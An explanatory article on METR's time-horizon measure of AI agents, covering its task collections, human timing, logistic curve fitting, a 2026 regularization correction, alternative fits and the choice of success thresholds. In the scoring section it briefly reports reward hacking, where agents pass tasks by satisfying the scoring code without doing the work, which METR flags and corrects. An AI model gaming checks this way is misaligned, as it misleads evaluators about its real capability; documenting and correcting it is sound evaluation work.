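# How AI agent success rates decline as tasks get longer

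## What is measured when success is set against task length

AI agents succeed less often at tasks that take people longer. An AI agent combines an AI model, usually a large language model, with a control loop and tools such as a command line. The control loop is a program that returns the result of each action to the model so it can choose the next one. This lets the model take many steps on one task, such as writing a program, running it, reading the error message and trying again. Researchers measure the decline by running an agent on many tasks of different lengths, counting how often it succeeds at each, and drawing a curve through the results. This success curve gives the agent's probability of success as a function of human time, the time a skilled person with little prior context takes to do the same task.

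Much of the evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests the capabilities of AI systems. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR assembled 170 tasks, timed people on most of them, and ran AI models released between 2019 and 2025 on the same tasks.

David Rein, a co-author, explained the choice of human time as the measure in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. An ordinary benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) covers one field at roughly one level of difficulty. Models do badly on it at first, then get nearly everything right, after which it cannot distinguish a good model from a better one. Human time puts a three-second question and an eight-hour project on the same scale. Rein's second reason was that models could already solve mathematics olympiad problems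 that very few people can solve, yet still failed at errands not much harder than booking a flight. Ranking problems by how few people can do them misses that weakness, and Rein hoped that length would capture it better.

### The tasks and how METR scores them

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. They come from three collections and mainly cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

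The shortest tasks are the 66 Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. One is a multiple-choice question about which of run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md is a shell script, which people answer in about three seconds. Another 97 tasks, from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), take people between 1 minute and 30 hours. A typical one, which takes a person 56 minutes, is to write a Python script that converts data from one JSON layout to another, working out the conversion rules from sample files. The last seven tasks come from RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench), a set of machine learning research problems that all count as eight hours long. One of these is to work out how a neural network's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside it, have been scrambled, and undo the scrambling.

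Kwa and colleagues estimate that the easiest meaningful step of a real software project, such as configuring a common package, can be done in ten minutes. The shortest tasks that could stand alone as a paid piece of work take about an hour.

In January 2026 METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks. It added 73, all from HCAST, dropped 15, and changed the description or the human time of another 53, mostly because the old version was confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31.

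METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. This is straightforward for the many tasks that have a right answer. Other tasks produce a score on a continuous scale, and for these METR sets a passing threshold based on human performance. On HCAST, the threshold is the target score that human participants were also trying to reach, and on RE-Bench it is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. An agent that just misses the threshold gets a zero, as does one that gave up at the first step.

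An agent can also pass a task by satisfying the scoring code without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. According to METR's running list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, software and staff flag suspicious runs, several people review them, and METR corrects the scores where necessary.

METR runs each agent on the same task several times because it may pass on one attempt and fail on the next. The 2025 paper used about eight runs per task, and METR now uses six. An agent that passes five of six runs has a success rate of 83% on that task. Many tasks belong to families of related problems, and METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of nine counts as three tasks. Success rates tend to fall as human time increases, though they scatter a good deal. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to them,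 called the agent's success curve.

### Human time

To find out how long a task takes people, METR hires contractors who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as fast as they can. The 2025 paper uses more than 800 of these attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

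Different people take very different amounts of time to do the same task, so METR averages the times of successful attempts with a geometric mean. This multiplies the times together and takes the root that matches how many there are, such as a cube root for three times. If three contractors need 1, 3 and 9 hours, the geometric mean is 3 hours, while the ordinary average is 4 hours 20 minutes. Rein said the aim was to keep one very slow person from dominating the figure. Ordinary averages would have been about 25% higher, according to a later note for METR by one of the paper's main authors.

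Only 286 of 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, and METR leaves out the failures when it calculates how long tasks take people. It excludes them because contractors often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But someone who gives up after five hours still provides some evidence that the task takes longer than that, so excluding failures makes tasks look shorter than they are. A reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), found that counting failed attempts raises agents' results by 28–47%. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, the 2025 paper had no human attempts to use, so the researchers estimated the times themselves.

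Human time leaves out part of what people usually mean by difficulty. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, pointed out to Rein that multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes most people a couple of minutes, and that solving a simple differential equation takes about as long for someone who knows how, but far fewer people know how. Rein agreed and said that METR wanted to factor out expertise and measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires, though he called that idea "mushy" and hard to put into practice.

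Familiarity with the code greatly affects how long a task takes. Kwa and colleagues tested a small number of real changes to METR's own software, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make them as the code's maintainers. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. The agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times, and lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. This is why METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, not by an experienced team member.

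### The time horizon and how people misread it

A time horizon summarizes the success curve in one number. The 50% horizon is the human time at which an agent's fitted curve passes through 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. Because the curve falls with length, the 80% horizon is always shorter. For the models in the 2025 paper, it was four to six times shorter.

If an agent has a 50% horizon of 6 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour, its curve predicts that it will succeed at 80% of the tasks that take a person one hour and half of those that take six. These rates are averages over tasks of the same length, so the agent may pass some of those tasks every time and others never.

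The 6 hours refer to how long the task takes a person, regardless of how long the agent runs. The most common mistake is to read them as the time the agent can work on its own. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions: they often write in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error, and they have less to look up. The hypothetical agent might finish a six-hour task in one hour, or run for ten hours on a task it never solves.

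A long list of short jobs also doesn't count as a long task. METR treats 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each take one and never need to talk. The invented agent would get about 800 of them right if they were like the one-hour tasks on its curve, and its success rate would not fall if the list were longer. METR's idea of a task of many hours is something like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried.

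People also misread a horizon as a reason to give an agent every shorter task. The note for METR rejects this because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, particularly where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. The invented agent, for example, fails one in five one-hour tasks, even though one hour is far below its 50% horizon.

An 8-hour horizon likewise does not mean that an agent can do a day of someone's job. An employee has knowledge of the project that the contractors lacked, and most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade. The tasks are also mostly about software, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

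Horizon estimates can be very imprecise. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. When METR moved to the larger collection in 2026, the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while those of two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR attributed these shifts mainly to the change of tasks and to chance variation between runs. Horizons measured on different sets of tasks are therefore not directly comparable.

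### From the 2025 result to late 2026

According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the original research, the agents of early 2025 succeeded at almost 100% of tasks that took people less than 4 minutes and under 10% of those that took more than about 4 hours. Across all the models in the research paper, the logarithm of the time people took accounted for about four fifths of the variation in average success rates. Kwa and colleagues also estimate that the 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (2025), doubling roughly every seven months.

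METR suggested that agents fail more often on longer tasks because they seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the skill or knowledge needed for single actions. That is plausible, but the correlation between task length and failure cannot establish it, since tasks that take people longer may also contain harder single steps.

The researchers read failed runs to get some idea of what goes wrong. In 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4, the most common fault was repeating an action that had already failed, which happened in 12 cases. OpenAI's later o1 did this in only two of 32 failures, but in 16 of the 32 it abandoned the task too early. The comparison is loose because o1 solved more of the tasks, so its failures came from harder ones.

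At least one set of tasks did not show the expected pattern. OpenAI built the SWE-Lancer benchmark from about 1,400 freelance software jobs with real prices. A job's price should be a fair proxy for the hours it takes, but the note for METR acknowledges that price did not correlate with a model's success rate and offers no explanation. Price is a rougher measure than recorded time, so this does not overturn METR's result, but it is a reason not to assume that every collection of tasks will show the same decline.

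The 2025 figures are out of date. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and by May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not support reliable figures above 16 hours. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), came out that November and included much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the update that cites The Information, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

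## Fitting a logistic curve to the logarithm of human time

METR fits a separate curve to each agent's results. The input is a table with one row per task, giving the task's human time and the share of the agent's runs that passed, usually out of six or eight. METR assumes that the agent's probability of success on a task with human time t follows the formula

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

and looks for the values of h and β that best match the table.

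When t equals h, (t/h)^β is 1 whatever the value of β, so p is one half and h is the 50% horizon. The odds of failure, meaning the number of failures per success, equal (t/h)^β, so the slope β determines how quickly those odds rise with task length. The invented agent, with a 50% horizon of 6 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour, has a slope of about 0.77, which means a task six times as long carries four times the odds of failure. The agent fails once for every 16 successes on ten-minute tasks (a 94% success rate), once for every four successes on one-hour tasks (80%), and four times for every success on 36-hour tasks (20%).

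Another agent with the same 6-hour horizon but a slope β of 1.5 would pass 94% of the one-hour tasks and 6% of the 36-hour ones. If β is very large, the success rate drops from nearly 100% to nearly 0% around h. The curve flattens toward a horizontal line at 50% as β approaches zero.

The same formula can be written as the log odds of success: ln(p/(1−p)) = β(ln h − ln t). Plotted against the logarithm of human time, the log odds form a straight line with slope −β, instead of an S-shaped curve. Statisticians call fitting such a line logistic regression.

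Kwa and colleagues adapted the formula from item response theory, a set of statistical methods for scoring exams. An exam board normally estimates each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. METR instead uses the logarithm of human time as the difficulty, so it can express an agent's ability in minutes or hours. Testing a new agent also leaves the horizons of older agents unchanged, because no task's difficulty depends on who solved it. However, METR has to assume that tasks that take humans longer are generally harder for agents, an assumption the exam board does not need.

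### Why METR uses the logarithm

METR's tasks range from about one second to 30 hours, a factor of roughly 100,000. On a linear scale, tasks under 30 seconds would all sit in the first 0.03% of the axis. An extra half hour also quadruples the length of a ten-minute task but barely changes that of a 20-hour one. A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 20 minutes is as wide as the step from 10 to 20 hours.

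Kwa and colleagues also found that when several people do the same task, their times are roughly log-normal, meaning that they vary by ratios rather than by a fixed number of minutes. One METR researcher gave a more intuitive argument for using the logarithm in the comments on *How to game the METR plot*, a critical blog post from late 2025. A grocery trip, for example, consists of driving to the shop, shopping and driving back. If each step up in complexity combines several tasks from the level below, human time multiplies at every step, and its logarithm rises evenly.

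The blogger complained that the method makes exponential growth in horizons almost inevitable. To show this, the blogger used only each agent's overall accuracy on HCAST, assumed a slope of 0.7 for every agent, and still recovered the exponential trend. Another METR researcher replied that the logistic curve was not responsible, since a crude straight-line fit also gave an exponential trend. The researcher attributed the trend to the tasks being spread fairly evenly over log time and agents' raw scores on them rising at a steady rate.

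The reply resolves the concern about the logistic formula, but the horizon still depends heavily on the use of the logarithm. One commenter pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 75% across METR's tasks, GPT-5 about 70% and o3 about 66%, yet Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice GPT-5's and three times o3's. The scores and the horizons both describe the progress correctly. The horizon is more informative only to the extent that each doubling of human time makes tasks harder for agents by about the same amount.

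Two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), tested whether task difficulty for AI agents rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, they refitted METR's results for 26 AI models and 228 tasks, replacing the logarithm with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces and fitted to the data. The spline was close to a straight line in log time over most of the range, but it was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult for agents than shorter ones.

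Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold rise. The spline changed the 2-to-15-minute horizons of older agents most, moving some outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The way METR timed people may partly explain the flat stretch. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead can make an easy task look as long as a harder one.

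### Finding h and β

METR chooses h and β by maximum likelihood, which means picking the values that would make the agent's actual record most probable. Each task contributes

w × [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)]

where S is the share of runs that passed, p is the success rate the curve predicts for that task, and w is the task's weight. The best fit is the one with the highest total. All the contributions are negative, so a good fit keeps them close to zero.

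If the curve predicts an 80% chance of success on a task, a pass adds −0.22 to the log-likelihood and a failure adds −1.61. At 99.9%, a pass adds almost nothing, but a failure adds −6.9. Maximum likelihood therefore penalizes confident wrong predictions very heavily, which causes problems on easy tasks.

The weight w follows METR's square-root rule for task families, a compromise between weighting all tasks equally and weighting all families equally. Equal task weights would let a few large families dominate the result, while equal family weights would make a family of 20 tasks count no more than a single stand-alone task. Barry reviewed the whole procedure in a research note for METR (March 2026) and found that dropping the weights changes horizons by less than 10%.

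METR calculates its confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which simulates having assembled a different collection of tasks. It draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family and runs within each task in the same way, recalculates the weights and refits the curve. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The 95% interval excludes the highest and lowest 2.5% of the resulting horizons.

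The three levels are there because results within a task family resemble each other, as do repeated runs of one task. Six runs on each of 228 tasks make nearly 1,400 results, and treating them all as independent would make the interval much too narrow. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. An unusually easy selection raises every agent's horizon together, so Kwa and colleagues trust the trend across agents more than any one agent's figure.

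The intervals still omit some uncertainty because the bootstrap treats every human time as exact. When ErnestScribbler allowed for the uncertainty in those times, the intervals became 14% wider. The bootstrap also assumes the logistic shape. Another commenter on *How to game the METR plot* dropped that assumption and estimated the success rate at each length only from tasks of similar length. The trend hardly changed, but the intervals grew because tasks of five minutes or 20 hours no longer helped to estimate a two-hour horizon, as they do under the logistic formula. Using those tasks makes the estimate more precise if the formula has the right shape, but introduces error otherwise.

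### A horizon lower than the results suggest

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, performed best in METR's March 2025 results, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* notes that the model passed about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, give or take 15 percentage points. The raw success rates would put its horizon at around two hours.

The low figure came from the next group, tasks lasting two to four hours, none of which Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed. A smooth curve can't stay at 60% and then drop straight to zero, so it has to start falling earlier to come close to those failures. As a result, the fitted curve ran below the 95% interval for the actual success rates both at 30 minutes to one hour and at one to two hours.

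The two-to-four-hour group contained only six tasks. Most were "capture the flag" contests, cybersecurity puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The blogger suspected that Anthropic had avoided training its models on such material because it could be misused. Whether or not this is true, the six tasks were enough to pull the leading agent's estimated horizon well below the length at which its success rate actually fell through 50%.

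### Why a better record can give a lower horizon

Agents that can do hours of work still occasionally fail at tasks that take a few minutes. The logistic curve predicts few such failures because it quickly approaches 100% as tasks get shorter. If it predicts 99.9% success on a group of easy tasks and the agent passes 90% of them, the likelihood for that group is about as low as if the curve had predicted 50%. The best way to improve the fit is usually to lower β, which makes the curve shallower and reduces its predictions for easy tasks, so failures there lower the likelihood less.

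To see how much this matters, Barry took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, the agent with the longest 50% horizon at the time, and changed every failure on a task under 15 minutes into a success. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

The straight-line version of the formula helps explain the result. Failures on easy tasks lower the left end of the line, so turning them into successes raises it. Because the results on long tasks stay the same, the line tilts around a point somewhere among the longer tasks, and its right end falls. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 gets longer because it lies to the left of that point, while the 50% horizon lies to the right and gets shorter.

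The horizons of the two curves imply that the slope rises from about 0.6 to about 0.95 and that the curves cross near five and a half hours. On one-minute tasks, the predicted failure rate falls from about 2% to 0.25%, which is consistent with the altered record because it has no failures at that length. On 30-hour tasks, predicted success falls from about 37% to 24%, although the agent did no worse on any long task.

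More long tasks would limit the tilting. METR's collection had none above 30 hours, so there was little data to constrain the right end of the line for an agent as capable as Opus 4.6. The same alteration did not substantially lower the 50% horizon of any other agent, because their horizons were further below the longest tasks. Dropping the SWAA tasks, which all take 30 seconds or less, changes horizons by less than 10%. This suggests that the influential failures are mostly on tasks of a few minutes, not on SWAA's single-step questions.

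The problem arises because the curve has only two parameters, so the slope that fits the easy tasks also determines the curve's shape at ten or 20 hours. For the same reason, an agent's 20% and 80% horizons are not fully independent of its 50% horizon, which METR (2026) lists among the measure's limitations.

### The regularization mistake

Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure made the curves even shallower. Its software used regularization, a penalty that statisticians often add to stop a fit from following chance patterns in the data too closely. The penalty was the square of β, so the fitted curves had smaller slopes and matched the results somewhat less closely than curves with the maximum-likelihood values of h and β would have.

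Flattening the line moves the 50% horizon further from the pivot, to the right for strong agents and to the left for weak ones. The penalty had therefore been raising the 50% horizons of the strongest agents and lowering those of the weakest, with little effect on those in between. It had also been lowering 80% horizons for all agents.

METR corrected the mistake on 3 March 2026. According to Barry, the correction cut the 50% horizons of recent agents by up to 20% and changed those of earlier agents less, though some earlier agents' 80% horizons changed by more. The penalty is still in the code, at one ten-thousandth of its former strength, because weakening it was simpler than removing it.

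Kwa and colleagues had varied the strength of the penalty in 2025 and reported that the trend in horizons was not sensitive to it. That check was reasonable for agents at the time, whose horizons were two hours at most and well inside the range of task lengths. By early 2026 the best agents' horizons were close to the upper end of that range, where a small change in slope changes the horizon a lot.

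### Other ways to fit the same results

The correction left the problem with easy tasks in place, so Barry tried a series of other fits.

The simplest correction is to cap the predicted success rate. Barry multiplied the logistic curve by 0.995, so it never predicts more than 99.5% success, however short the task. Research on human reliability, which finds that people fail at trivial tasks about once in 100 or 200 attempts, inspired the number. Because repeated runs of the same task tend to have similar results, a variant of this fit also let the agent's true success rate on each task vary around the curve.

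Another option is a curve that approaches 100% more slowly. The Cauchy curve, which Barry built from the arctangent function, does so extremely slowly. If a logistic and a Cauchy curve have the same 50% and 80% horizons, the Cauchy predicts only about 95% success on tasks where the logistic predicts 99.9%. A few failures on easy tasks therefore have little effect on its fit. Barry also tried the Weibull curve, which comes from the study of survival times.

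Least squares also fits a logistic curve, but it minimizes the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual success rates. No single difference can exceed 1. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% is therefore penalized about one and a half times as heavily as a failure at 80%, compared with more than four times as heavily under maximum likelihood.

Barry's non-parametric fits assume no formula. One is a rolling average of the success rate on all tasks within a factor of two of a given length. Another, local regression, fits a short straight line around each length and gives nearby tasks the most weight. Two more require only that the success rate never rises as tasks get longer. These fits follow the data closely, including its random variation. When Barry added random errors to the human times, in some cases the local regression for Opus 4.6 never fell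 below 50%, so Opus 4.6 had no 50% horizon.

The last repair gives all agents one shared slope. Barry arrived at it from the regularization mistake, which pulls every agent's slope toward zero for no good reason. Because each slope is a noisy estimate, there is a case for pulling it toward the average of all agents instead. The harder Barry pulled the slopes toward the average, the better the curves predicted tasks left out of the fit, which led to a single value of β. The shared slope predicted such tasks better than any of the other fits. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed its advantage over METR's standard method and adopted it as the baseline for their own work.

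With a shared slope, one agent's failures on easy tasks can no longer flatten its curve by themselves. But a shared slope also rules out differences in how steeply agents' success rates decline. Every agent's 80% horizon becomes the same fraction of its 50% horizon, a little under a fifth in Barry's fit, so the 80% horizon adds no information about an agent beyond its 50% horizon.

For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from the reasonable fits differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of about 2. Most other agents' horizons varied less. Across recent agents, the alternative fits lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Almost all these values lie inside METR's confidence intervals, but only because the intervals are so wide. At each success rate, the changes mostly go in the same direction, which chance variation would not produce. METR's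 standard curve tends to overestimate recent agents' 50% horizons and underestimate their 80% horizons.

Errors in the human times add to the flattening, because they put some hard tasks among the short ones and some easy tasks among the long ones. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of the task's true length. To correct for these errors, Barry added more random errors to the times, measured how the horizons shifted, and extrapolated back to error-free times. The table shows three of the fits for Opus 4.6 before and after the correction. The uncorrected figures are approximate because they come from reversing the percentage changes Barry published.

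| Fit for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50%, corrected | 80%, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 11 h 55 min | 1 h 10 min | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Logistic, 99.5% ceiling | 11 h 15 min | 1 h 15 min | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 25 min |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 35 min | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min |

Adding the ceiling changes the 50% horizon only modestly, while sharing the slope lowers it by about three and a half hours. After the correction, the three 50% horizons are within an hour of each other, and the shared-slope figure has moved least. This is some reason to think 12 hours was too high, but it is weak evidence for any particular replacement because the size of the correction is very uncertain. Barry could not rule out a true reduction of anywhere between zero and 60%.

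## How the success threshold and the slope change the reported horizon

A fitted success curve has a horizon for every success rate, and 50% and 80% are only the two that METR publishes. To find the others, set the logistic formula equal to the chosen success rate p. This gives (t/h)^β = 1/p − 1, and solving for t gives the horizon at p:

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50% the bracket equals 1, which leaves h. It equals 1/4 at 80%, 1/9 at 90% and 1/99 at 99%. Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon as the human time at which an agent's true success curve reaches the chosen rate. Their definition doesn't use the logistic formula, and it works for any curve that always falls as tasks get longer.

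The formula also gives the slope from two published horizons, because β = ln 4 / ln(50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon). The invented agent's 50% horizon is six hours, which is six times its 80% horizon, so its slope is ln 4 / ln 6, or 0.77. With that slope, its 90% horizon is 21 minutes, its 95% horizon is 8 minutes and its 99% horizon is about 1 minute. Halving the odds of failure divides the horizon by about 2.4. If work is worth automating only at 98% success, this agent is suitable for tasks of up to a little over two minutes.

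Now take a steeper agent with the same 50% horizon of 6 hours but a slope of 1.2.

| Success rate | Invented agent (β = 0.77) | Steeper agent (β = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 min | 8 min |
| 95% | 8 min | 31 min |
| 90% | 21 min | 58 min |
| 80% | 1 h | 1 h 53 min |
| 50% | 6 h | 6 h |
| 20% | 36 h | 19 h |

A chart of 50% horizons would show the two agents as equal at six hours, but the steeper agent is better at shorter tasks and worse at longer ones. On ten-minute tasks it fails about once in 75 attempts, compared with once in 17 for the invented agent, which has the flatter slope. On 24-hour tasks it succeeds 16% of the time, compared with 25%. The steeper agent is the better choice for someone with many one-hour tasks. Someone with a day-long problem whose solution is easy to check might prefer the flatter agent, since each attempt is more likely to succeed.

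### Published horizons at 50% and 80%

The table below applies the same arithmetic to real agents. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's figures for GPT-5 and o3, and METR's 50% horizon for xAI's Grok 4. The ratios for Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from a commenter on the blog post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, and the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Barry's note for METR.

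| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied slope β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 | 0.91 |
| Grok 4 | 1 h 50 min | 15 min | 7.1 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.6 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | about 1 h 10 min | about 10 | about 0.6 |

The slopes are only loosely comparable. The Opus 4.6 figures come from the larger task collection and the corrected fit, while the other four come from the older collection and a different fit. That fit included a penalty that made every slope somewhat too shallow. Kwa and colleagues also give o3 a longer 50% horizon, about 110 minutes.

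METR describes the trends in 50% and 80% horizons as very similar. The reason is easiest to see in logarithms:

ln(80% horizon) = ln h − 1.39/β

If β stays the same from one agent to the next, the last term is a constant, and the two trends are parallel lines on a logarithmic chart with the same doubling time. β did stay roughly the same for years. In the commenter's list of 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the ratio of the two horizons varies between 3.5 and 6.8 with no obvious trend. This twofold variation is small compared with the growth in the 50% horizon, which rose from under a minute to more than two hours over the same period.

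From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose only from 25 minutes to 27. Opus 4.5 therefore looks like either a large improvement or almost none, depending on the threshold. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the slope hardly changed, and both horizons grew about two and a half times.

It is doubtful that the 50% and 80% horizons have really diverged. If Opus 4.5 had the same slope as GPT-5, its 80% horizon of 27 minutes would imply a 50% horizon of about two and a half hours, well within METR's very wide 95% interval for Opus 4.5. A few failures on short tasks can flatten a slope this much, and how well the shared-slope model fits suggests that much of the variation in slope between agents is noise.

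However, Opus 4.6 has a similarly shallow slope. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* also found that the slopes of OpenAI's models have become shallower over time (p ≈ 0.04, one-sided test). It called this trend quite noisy, and across all companies the trend became statistically significant only once Opus 4.5 was included.

### Choosing between 50%, 80% and 99%

The main argument for a 50% threshold is statistical. The information that one run provides about the log odds of success is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. This is 0.25 at 50%, 0.16 at 80% and 0.0099 at 99%, so about 25 runs at 99% provide as much information as one run at 50%. The 50% horizon also equals h, while any other horizon depends on the slope β too and is affected by errors in estimating it.

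Barry's checks mostly support this. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a model might have seen them in training. Excluding them generally changed 50% horizons by 5–10%, and 80% horizons by more. Random errors in the human times lowered 80% horizons for agents in general, but had little effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5. The growth rate is even more stable. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

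The advantage shrinks for agents near the upper end of the task range. Without the public tasks, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of RE-Bench problems. Opus 4.6 always solved one of these, which Opus 4.5 had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can matter. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the same agent and does not take the 12-hour figure literally. METR (2026) reports significantly tighter intervals for recent agents with the expanded task collection.

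The 80% horizon is also hard to estimate. Several of the 80% horizons in the table fall between 15 and 27 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that success rates change little with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small change in success rate in that range moves the horizon a long way. Researchers also disagree about whether published 80% horizons are too short or too long.

The argument for an 80% threshold is that it is closer to how people use agents. At 50%, half the work is wrong, which is tolerable if automated tests catch the failures and the agent can easily try again. It is much less tolerable if a person has to read everything to find the failures, or if a failed attempt does damage.

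Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the 80% threshold to compare horizons estimated from benchmarks with horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. The estimates convert the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, into a METR-style horizon. For the same models, they are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon, which works out at about 12 minutes, and 41 times as long as Google's.

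The threshold alone is unlikely to explain a gap of that size, but it may contribute. If an agent's slope is 0.8 on benchmark tasks and 0.5 on real work, its 80% horizon is a sixth of its 50% horizon on the benchmark and a sixteenth on real work. The gap between the two settings is therefore nearly three times as wide at 80% as at 50%. Some of the gap could also come from conversion, because the comparison is between measured horizons and converted ones.

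Users might care most about the 99% horizon, but METR says it doesn't report one because measuring it accurately would require many more tasks. Those tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and makes reliable human times harder to get. The invented agent's 99% horizon, for instance, is about a minute, and a person can spend longer than that reading the instructions. The result would also be more sensitive to choices in the analysis and to broken tasks, since a flawless agent would score only 99% if a bug made one task in a hundred impossible.

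Multiplying the invented agent's curve by 0.995, the ceiling that Barry tried, reproduces this sensitivity. With h and β unchanged, the agent's 80% horizon drops from 60 minutes to 58, and its 99% horizon drops from 57 seconds to 23.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. That holds only if the slope stays constant. If the slope falls from 0.8 to 0.6, roughly the change from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon has to grow by a factor of 1.8 to keep the 80% horizon unchanged, and by a factor of almost 7 to keep the 99% horizon unchanged. The 99% trend could therefore diverge widely from the 50% trend even if the 80% trend barely does.

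### Human performance as the threshold

People also fail more often on METR's longer tasks, so a fixed success threshold doesn't show how an agent compares with a person. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes using the human success rate at each task length as the threshold instead. METR fitted logistic curves to both its contractors' attempts and the agents'. The human-relative horizon is the task length at which the agent's curve crosses the human one. If the agent's curve is steeper, the agent is more reliable than people on tasks shorter than that and less reliable on longer ones.

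Setting the two log odds equal gives the crossing point, where β_H and h_H belong to the human curve:

ln t = (β ln h − β_H ln h_H) / (β − β_H)

The contractors' 50% horizon is 98 minutes, and their slope is about 0.55 (the post's 0.38 per doubling of task length, divided by ln 2). GPT-5's 50% horizon is about 40 minutes longer, but its slope is steeper, so its success rate falls to the contractors' level at about four and a half hours. Its human-relative horizon is therefore roughly twice its 50% horizon.

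The blogger argues that 50% becomes an odd requirement as tasks get longer. Extending the human curve to month-long tasks gives a success rate of about 3%, so it is unclear why an AI should need 50% to count as human-level. A 50% horizon also stays finite unless the slope falls to zero, which would mean that task length has no effect on success. An agent that does better than people on short tasks only needs to match their slope to stay ahead at every length.

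By this measure, the blogger found a doubling time of 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. A hyperbolic trend, which reaches infinity at a definite date, fitted better than an exponential one, though the blogger warned that this result depended heavily on which models were included. Under the hyperbolic trend, AI would overtake the contractors at every task length by September 2026.

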